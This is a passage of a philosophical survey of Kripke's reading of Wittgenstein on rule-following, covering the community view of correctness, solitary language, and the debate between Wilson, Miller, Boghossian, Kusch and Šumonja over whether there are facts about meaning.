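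On this reading, Kripke's verdict on Crusoe is quite mild. Miller doubts that it settles the case of someone who has been solitary from birth. We could say that such a person followed rules if we imagined them as a member of our community, but this does not obviously show that they could follow rules without one. Miller leaves this open and, for his own purposes, takes "considered in isolation" to mean a lifelong solitary. If that is what Kripke means, the private language argument does threaten the Crusoe with the cube. Azzouni (2010), in *The Rule-Following Paradox and the Impossibility of Private Rule-Following*, notes that readers have also seen a threat to the individualistic picture of mathematics, on which a Crusoe could do mathematics without any community.

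### The majority does not decide what is correct

Kripke explicitly rejects the view that the correct answer to 68 + 57 is whatever most people would say, though many summaries attribute it to Kripke's Wittgenstein. He considers a theory that uses the answers almost everyone in the community would give to define the function we mean by "plus". He says this theory would state truth conditions for "By 'plus' we mean such-and-such a function" and would be "a social, or community-wide, version of the dispositional theory", open to at least some of the same objections as the original. A community can only answer finitely many questions, and all its members might make the same mistake.

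Miller finds a related misreading in Verheggen, Davidson and Paul Horwich, who all take Kripke's Wittgenstein to hold that what the community means determines what each speaker means. But the skeptic can also ask what fact makes the community mean addition. If the skeptic is right that there is no such fact for one person, adding more people does not supply one.

Blackburn uses an orchestra to show what it would be like if agreement directly set the standard of correctness. Suppose the players have no score and no memory of how the piece goes. A player alone could not play a wrong note, but when most of the orchestra is playing a C major chord, a player can hit a note that clashes, and the others can object. Addition does not work like this. Blackburn says he would not be wrong to go on saying that 57 + 68 is 125, even if everyone else suddenly began to say it is 5.

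Kripke's Wittgenstein can accept that a whole community could be mistaken, because he describes when people call an answer correct and does not define "correct" as "what most people say". If everyone came to answer "5" to "68 + 57", they would call "5" correct, but we can still say now that they would be mistaken or would have changed what they mean by "+". His account is less comforting for the one person who goes on answering "125", because the others would be justified, by their own standards, in saying that this person had stopped meaning what they mean.

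They could still say he means something, because Miller's extended assertibility conditions also cover speakers who mean something unusual. Suppose Jones calls things "green" just when they are hexagonal. We may then say he means *hexagonal* by "green", because this is how we would use "green" if we were disposed to assert "'green' means hexagonal". The ascription is useful because we then know what to expect from him.

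Miller also uses Davidson's example of Mrs Malaprop, who says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means a nice arrangement of epithets. Her listener would never use the words that way, but can work out what she means and how she will probably use them next. Davidson thinks speakers need to interact with others but don't need to mean the same things by the same words, and Miller argues that the skeptical solution is consistent with this. Still, Jones can't differ from us too much. We have to be able to imagine using the word as he does, so he and we must find many of the same things similar. Kripke says that someone who deviates from the community in enough respects, and whom nobody can correct, cannot take part in its life or communicate with it.

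### Is a community better off than a person alone?

Blackburn's main objection is that a community cannot answer the skeptic any better than an individual can. He imagines a "thoroughly Goodmanned community", named after the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented bent predicates like those the skeptic uses. Its members received the same explanations of "+" but took them in different ways. They have agreed so far only because nobody has asked about a case where their rules differ. The skeptic can ask what makes it true that we are not such a community. If we answer that we simply treat one another as following the same rule, Blackburn replies that an individual can do the same. He compares the members of a community to the stages of one person's life. Jones today can treat Jones yesterday as having followed the same rule, just as Smith can treat Jones as following the same rule as Smith.

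Miller answers in a footnote that the stages of one life do not make up a community, because the members of a community must be able to interact in language at a given time. This is only a definition unless there is a reason interaction matters. One reason might be that if Jones tells Smith that he has made a mistake, Smith can insist that the mistake is Jones's, whereas yesterday's Jones can't defend himself.

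But Jones can find his mistakes without an opponent. Suppose he is alone, works out 68 + 57, writes "115", and checks the sum the next morning. He gets 125 and crosses out the old answer. He has a use for saying that "115" seemed right yesterday but was not, so "it seemed right" and "it was right" have different assertibility conditions when they are about the past. Blackburn makes a similar point about the diarist. If the diarist uses "S" to predict when other sensations will occur, some predictions will fail, and it would be ludicrous to go on thinking that whatever seems right is right.

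A defender of Kripke can reply that the solitary person still decides, by present inclination, which answer to cross out or whether to blame a failed prediction on the use of "S". This is true, but it is also true of a community whose members all agree. They can correct yesterday's consensus, but nobody outside the community can correct today's. A member of a community does have an advantage over a solitary person, because others can tell them that their current answer is wrong. This supports a weaker claim than Kripke's, namely that a person alone has fewer ways of discovering mistakes but does not entirely lose the distinction between being right and seeming right.

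### Conditions that mention nobody else

Boghossian argues that the skeptical solution could not rule out a solitary language even if it described our practice correctly. Kripke says we should look at the circumstances in which people actually ascribe meaning, and not reason in advance about what those circumstances ought to be. Boghossian thinks Kripke has no choice, because without truth conditions for "Jones means addition", we can't work out when people ought to assert it and can only record when they do. But finding that people always compare Jones with a community would show only that our own language is not solitary, not that every possible language has to involve a community.

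Kusch, in *Intersubjectivity and assertability conditions* (2006), sets out the reasoning that Boghossian attacks. Kusch calls it the "official road" and thinks Kripke seems to favor it. The first step is to reject meaning determinism, roughly the view that a speaker's state of mind settles in advance how to use a word. The second is to replace classical realism with assertibility conditions, and the third is to argue that the assertibility conditions we actually have rule out the private model. Kusch, a committed defender of Kripke, also distinguishes an "improved road" to the same result, which he thinks is a better argument.

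Kripke's official argument can avoid Boghossian's objection if its conclusion is modest. The private model is a claim about how to analyze our notion of following a rule, and the conditions under which we apply that notion are relevant to whether the analysis is right. Kripke could therefore reject the private model without showing that no other creatures could have a solitary language. Boghossian takes him to have promised that stronger conclusion, which the official argument is not enough to establish.

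Boghossian also doubts that our assertibility conditions mention a community. He proposes that we may say Jones means addition by "+" if Jones has answered most of the "+" questions he has met so far with the sum. This condition mentions nobody but Jones. Boghossian credits Goldfarb with observing that nothing in the skeptic's conclusion rules it out. The condition can use the word "sum" because the skeptic did not question the facts of arithmetic, and Kripke insists that he may use our ordinary language to describe our practice.

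Boghossian then argues, following McGinn, that Kripke's condition depends on this simpler one. Suppose Smith knows he is drunk and keeps making mistakes in arithmetic. It would be absurd for him to require Jones to agree with his answers. Smith should require agreement only when he is adding reliably, that is, giving the sum. But then the condition is really that Jones give the sum, and it need not mention Smith.

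Kripke's Wittgenstein could reply that someone has to judge whether Jones gave the sum. If Smith judges, he relies on his own calculations or on other people's, so he is still comparing Jones with the community. This reply is weak, because we rely on our own judgment to apply any condition, even the condition for saying that it is raining, and we do not conclude that rain involves a community. The reply is stronger if Jones is alone and has to apply Boghossian's condition to himself. He then has to judge whether his answers were sums by the same inclinations that produced them. He can check his work later, as he did with "115", but he cannot ask anyone else.

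Even so, Crusoe might have reasons to ascribe meaning to himself. *Considered in Isolation* (2024) defends a reading on which ascriptions of meaning are useful fictions and argues that they may be useful even when an isolated individual makes them or is their subject. Suppose Crusoe counted his stores while he had a fever. Before he decides how much to eat, he needs to know whether he was really adding or just writing down numbers.

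## Does the solution deny that there are facts about meaning?

Someone who calls meaning ascriptions useful fictions denies that they report facts. Readers of Kripke disagree about whether his Wittgenstein denies this too, because the book contains remarks that point in opposite directions:

- On pages 70–71, Kripke writes that Wittgenstein agrees with the skeptic that there is "no fact as to whether I mean plus or quus".
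- On page 73, he writes that utterances that look like assertions need not have the role of "stating facts".
- On pages 77–78, he writes that meaning ascriptions can be legitimate without corresponding facts: "No supposition that 'facts correspond' to those assertions is needed."
- On page 86, he asks whether we may not properly put "It is a fact that" in front of these same assertions. He replies that Wittgenstein holds a deflationary view of truth, on which calling a statement true, or presumably a fact, simply affirms it.

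The first three remarks seem to deny that there are facts about meaning, and the fourth seems to allow them. Kripke also says that Wittgenstein wants to deny only a "superlative fact" that philosophers wrongly attach to ordinary phrases such as "the fact that Jones meant addition". A reader therefore has to decide whether "no fact" on pages 70–71 rules out facts of any kind or only superlative ones.

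### The non-factualist reading

Most early commentators, including Wright, McGinn and Boghossian, took Kripke's Wittgenstein to be a non-factualist about meaning. Wright compares him with Hume, who on Wright's reading held that someone who calls an act wrong projects a feeling onto the world rather than reporting a moral fact. On the corresponding view of meaning, Smith's remark that Jones means addition expresses Smith's acceptance of Jones and does not describe Jones.

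Boyd explains why someone who thinks there are no facts about meaning would not simply call meaning ascriptions false. People who say they have seen a ghost say something false, because there are no ghosts. If every meaning ascription were false in the same way, nobody would ever mean anything, which is the radical conclusion that Kripke's Wittgenstein rejects. A non-factualist can avoid it by saying that meaning ascriptions were never meant to state facts, so the lack of a fact does not make them false.

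The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also considers a philosopher who accepts that all meaning ascriptions are false but keeps them because they are useful, as J. L. Mackie did with moral judgments. This philosopher might tell us to say "Jones means addition" only when Jones's answers agree with ours. But this instruction is a norm, and the philosopher has already denied that anyone complies with one.

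Wright thinks that non-factualism about meaning leads to non-factualism about every other subject. Whether "Snow is white" is true depends on what the sentence means and on what the world is like. If it is not a factual matter what the sentence means, Wright argues, it is not a factual matter whether the sentence is true. Similarly, if whether an exhibition is worth visiting depends partly on how well the exhibits are presented, and good presentation is not entirely a factual matter, then whether the exhibition is worth visiting is not entirely a factual matter either. But "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. So unless a non-factual statement can be equivalent to a factual one, "Snow is white" does not state a fact. By the same argument, neither does "There are no facts about meaning", which the non-factualist presumably offers as a discovery.

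Boyd replies that, on a deflationary view, truth has no nature, so nothing determines whether a sentence is true. This inference is too quick, because a deflationist can agree that "Snow is white" would have been false if "snow" had meant coal. An example from Allan Gibbard, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from a related dispute, suggests a better reply. Suppose someone uses "good" to express approval and holds that things are good if and only if they are pleasurable. "This is pleasurable" states a fact and "This is good" does not, yet the speaker treats them as equivalent, because the equivalence expresses approval of all and only pleasurable things. Perhaps a sentence and the statement that it is true can differ in the same way. The comparison is imperfect, though, since "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white" seems trivial and does not seem to express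 anyone's attitude.

Boghossian argues that Kripke's Wittgenstein cannot accept the deflationary view and also deny that meaning ascriptions have truth conditions. On that view, as Boghossian describes it, any meaningful declarative sentence has truth conditions, and "Jones means addition by '+'" is such a sentence.

Boyd answers that "truth condition" has two senses. On the deflationary view, "Jones means addition" has a truth condition only in the sense that the sentence is true if and only if Jones means addition. Kripke's Wittgenstein denies that the sentence has a truth condition in the classical realist sense of the *Tractatus*. These claims are consistent, so Boghossian has not shown that the position contradicts itself. But the non-factualist now allows us to say that it is true, and even a fact, that Jones means addition, so he has to explain what the position still denies.

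### Wilson's reconstruction

George Wilson argues that Kripke's Wittgenstein never denied that there are facts about meaning. The short version of the skeptic's argument says that if Jones means something, some fact about Jones makes this so. Wilson splits this premise into two. Šumonja (2021), in *Kripke’s Wittgenstein and Semantic Factualism*, sets out the result for sentences, and for "Snow is white" it runs roughly as follows:

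1. Classical realism: if Jones means something by "Snow is white", then a possible fact, snow's being white, governs his correct use of the sentence.
2. The grounding requirement: if a possible fact governs Jones's use of the sentence, then facts about Jones make it the one that does.
3. The basic skeptical conclusion: no facts about Jones do this, for any possible fact.
4. The radical skeptical conclusion: Jones means nothing by "Snow is white", and nobody means anything by any sentence.

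The first three claims together imply the fourth, and the skeptic accepts all four. Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts the second and third but finds the fourth incredible, so he has to reject the first. He concludes that no sentence has truth conditions of the classical realist kind. Meaning ascriptions therefore lack them too, and Wilson takes this to be what Kripke means by "no fact" on pages 70–71. A correct meaning ascription may still describe a fact about the speaker.

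This reconstruction also removes an apparent gap in Kripke's argument. Boghossian found no step in the book from the claim that meaning ascriptions lack truth conditions to the claim that all sentences do, so he supplied one. Wilson replies that Kripke didn't need the step, because he rejects truth conditions for all sentences at once. Miller agrees with Wilson on this point, although he thinks Kripke's Wittgenstein is a non-factualist.

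Wilson illustrates the classical realist's mistake with a story about a divorce. Someone says that if Jones already knows Judy will divorce Jim in two weeks, then Judy must divorce Jim in two weeks. The speaker means only that we should not credit Jones with this knowledge unless the divorce takes place, but a Martian learning the language might think that Jones's knowledge forces Judy to go through with it. Wilson thinks the realist similarly misreads "If Jones means addition, he must answer '125'", which gives a condition for withdrawing the claim that Jones means addition.

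Miller (2015), in *Kripkeański Wittgenstein, faktualizm i znaczenie* (the Polish version of a paper first published in English in 2010), replies that the main problem is how a word can have conditions of correct use at all, even at a single moment, rather than influence over the future. This seems right about the skeptic's argument as a whole, although Kripke often puts the question in terms of past meaning and future use.

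### What kind of facts?

Wilson describes two ways in which Kripke's Wittgenstein could be a factualist. On the substantial version, "Jones means green by 'green'" states that Jones's use of the word fits well enough with what his community counts as justified and is sensitive to the word's role in the community's activities. These are facts about Jones, but they don't link his word to a property that fixes in advance every correct use of it. On the minimal version, the sentence states a fact only in the deflationary sense that it has conditions for assertion and we may put "It is true that" in front of it.

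According to Šumonja, Wilson admits that Kripke's text seems to put forward the minimal version but thinks philosophers should draw the substantial version from the skeptic's argument. He worries that the deflationary view treats every meaningful declarative sentence as a description of facts, whereas Wittgenstein warned against assuming that sentences with similar grammar have similar uses. Boyd, however, quotes a less definite remark in which Wilson says that, without a further account of what it is to state a fact, the skeptical solution should be "agnostic" about whether meaning ascriptions describe facts about speakers.

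Wilson also holds that what we mean by a word is settled only over time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kremer objects that this risks collapsing into subjectivism. If Jones's later use of "green" helps settle what he means by it, it is harder to call that use a mistake. Verheggen objected in 2003 that Wilson's target is too narrow. She thinks the paradox comes from a more general assumption, that things we can pick out without describing them in language set the standards for our words. These things could be ordinary features of our surroundings as well as abstract properties.

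Alex Byrne and Martin Kusch agree with Wilson, for different reasons, that Kripke's Wittgenstein rejects a philosophical account of facts about meaning, not the facts themselves. Byrne accepted Boghossian's claim that a deflationary view of truth rules out non-factualism. He concluded in 1996 that Kripke's Wittgenstein, who holds the deflationary view, must be a factualist who denies only the "superlative fact". Kusch, in *A Sceptical Guide to Meaning and Rules* (2006), relies on Boghossian and on Wright's argument that non-factualism spreads. Boyd reports that Kusch takes remarks like the one on page 73 to deny only that meaning ascriptions have truth conditions of the *Tractatus* kind. Wilson needs neither argument, because his reading rests on how Kripke gets from the radical conclusion to the rejection of classical realism.

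They also describe the remaining facts differently. Boyd complains that Byrne never explains whether these facts amount to more than our right to say "It is a fact that". Šumonja reports that Kusch gives them no role in explaining how people speak, which brings Kusch close to minimal factualism. But Kusch also writes that assertibility conditions give expressions their meaning, and Šumonja thinks this makes it sound as if one could state a word's meaning apart from the activities in which people use it. *With factualist friends, Kripke's Wittgenstein needs no enemies*, which is about Byrne's case, observes that almost everyone else reads Kripke's Wittgenstein as a non-factualist.

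Boyd uses Kripke's text to defend that majority reading. On page 73, Kripke contrasts utterances that state facts with others that do not. Kripke's Wittgenstein thinks no sentence has the kind of truth conditions described in the *Tractatus*, so the contrast cannot be between sentences with and without them. Boyd concludes that meaning ascriptions must fail to state facts in some further sense. He finds a similar contrast in Kripke's warning against treating numerals like "slab".

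This is a difficulty for Kusch's treatment of page 73, but the evidence for non-factualism is weaker than Boyd suggests. Kripke says there that such utterances *need* not state facts, and on pages 77–78 that no corresponding facts are *needed*. A factualist can accept both remarks. Only pages 70–71 contain a flat denial, which Wilson can read as denying the kind of fact the skeptic was looking for.

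### Do Wilson's facts survive the skeptic?

Miller argues that the skeptic can attack the substantial version with the original argument. Wilson says that our criteria for ascribing meaning impose requirements on speakers. Suppose one of these requires Jones to apply "green" only to green things. The skeptic can ask what makes this the requirement on Jones, rather than a requirement to apply "green" to grue things, which are green until a certain date and blue afterwards. Everything Jones and his community have done so far fits both. If no fact determines which requirement applies to Jones, the radical conclusion follows again.

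Wilson could give up the idea that such requirements govern the use of "green", and say only that we would stop ascribing this meaning to Jones if he used the word strangely enough. The skeptic would then have nothing to attack. But on this view, Jones could mean green by "green" even if there were no definite conditions for applying the word correctly. Miller doubts that this should be called factualism about meaning.

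Boyd thinks that Miller is not entitled to this criticism of Wilson. Miller supports it with Wright's argument that nothing settles which assertibility conditions a speaker associates with a sentence. If that argument works, it also rules out the assertibility conditions that Miller's own reading needs. If it fails, Miller cannot use it against Wilson.

Miller's later account describes assertibility conditions only in terms of speakers' dispositions, which the skeptic agrees they have. Wilson's requirements are supposed to separate correct uses from incorrect ones, and the skeptic says no fact can do that. Miller can therefore use the skeptic's argument against Wilson without undermining his own account, as long as he never treats his assertibility conditions as standards of correctness.

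### Miller's quasi-realism

Miller reaches non-factualism by adding to Wilson's argument the premise that meaning ascriptions state facts if and only if classical realism is true. Kripke's Wittgenstein rejects classical realism, so he must also reject factualism. In his 2020 paper, Miller develops this into a view modeled on Blackburn's quasi-realism about ethics.

Blackburn starts with the claim that people who say "Torture is wrong" are expressing an attitude. He then constructs a notion of truth for such remarks. As a first approximation, a moral remark is true if we would hold the attitude it expresses after taking every opportunity to improve our attitudes. He can then say that it is true that torture is wrong without using moral facts to explain why people say so.

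In Miller's version, Smith expresses trust that Jones will answer as the community does by saying that Jones means addition. Miller then describes when people make such remarks and why the practice is useful. From this he constructs a notion of truth on which "Jones means addition" is true if and only if Jones means addition, so he can accept what Kripke says on page 86. He still calls the view non-factualist because it explains talk of facts about meaning by starting from people's judgments, whereas a factualist starts from the facts.

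Blackburn has to explain how a sentence that expresses an attitude can occur inside a longer one. A person can say "If lying is wrong, getting your little brother to lie is wrong" without disapproving of lying. Philosophers call this the Frege–Geach problem, and it also arises for "If Jones means addition, he will answer '125'". Kripke's Wittgenstein says only that combining certain sentences with words like "if" and "not" is a primitive part of our language. Miller suggests that this may resemble Blackburn's "fast track", on which we point out why it is useful to treat such remarks as true or false and don't explain their grammar any further.

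Miller thinks two other problems are more serious. First, Blackburn explains moral talk using ordinary descriptions of people and their surroundings. Kripke's Wittgenstein has given up truth-conditional explanations of meaning for those descriptions too, so it is unclear what he can still use to explain anything. Second, Blackburn can start from one standard, that of a justified attitude, and construct another, truth. Miller's assertibility conditions are not standards of any kind, so he has to construct the difference between correct and incorrect use from materials that don't include it. He admits that this looks like an attempt to "conjure something out of nothing".

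### Facts that explain nothing

Šumonja thinks that Miller's extra premise is unnecessary. The skeptic relies on classical realism to reach the radical conclusion, so rejecting it is enough to block that conclusion. Miller replies that anything worth calling a fact about meaning must determine when a word applies correctly, and that if we give this up, nothing counts as a fact about meaning.

Šumonja also questions how Miller distinguishes meaning ascriptions from other sentences. For Kripke's Wittgenstein, "This is red" has no classical realist truth condition either. Miller calls non-factualism about color "shallow" because it merely follows from a general claim about sentences, and non-factualism about meaning "deep" because it comes directly from an argument about the nature of meaning. Šumonja sees no reason why the source of the argument should make meaning ascriptions any less factual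 than sentences about color.

Šumonja holds that there are facts about what people mean, but that these facts do not explain or justify how anyone speaks. He relies on Kripke's remark that Wittgenstein might even accept the theory that to mean addition is to be in a primitive state, if it is "taken in an appropriate way". Šumonja suggests this means agreeing that we cannot reduce meaning to anything else, while denying that it is a special state of mind that guides us.

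Miller had already objected to minimal factualism. He argues that even on a deflationary view, a sentence can be true or false only if there are standards for using it properly. The minimal factualist takes these standards for granted, although the skeptic has asked what makes them our standards. Šumonja replies that the skeptic can demand justification only up to a point. People can justify an answer by pointing to how they learned to add, and once they run out of reasons for it, they have no grounds left to doubt it either. On this view, we cannot sensibly ask whether our whole way of going on is correct.

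This answers someone who asks us to justify adding instead of quadding. But the skeptic can agree that we need no justification for adding and still ask what makes it true that we have been adding. Šumonja has to say that nothing makes it true except what we ordinarily count as showing that someone adds. In that case he and Miller largely agree, since both let us say it is a fact that Jones means addition but deny that this fact guides Jones to "125".

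They still disagree about whether "Jones means addition" differs in kind from a sentence like "There is a table here". Boyd mentions a test of Blackburn's that might separate the two. When we talk about tables, we have to think of ourselves as causally influenced by tables. When Smith says that Jones means addition, Jones's answers influence him, but the skeptic has argued that Jones's meaning addition consists neither in those answers nor in anything in Jones's mind. Šumonja objects that Kripke's Wittgenstein has no general test for whether a sentence describes something, and judges each kind of talk by its own criteria. People reach agreement about pain differently from how they reach it about tables, and Šumonja sees no reason to think that agreement about meaning is less factual because they reach it in yet another way. He gives the same reply to Wilson's worry that the deflationary view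 hides the differences between kinds of sentences.
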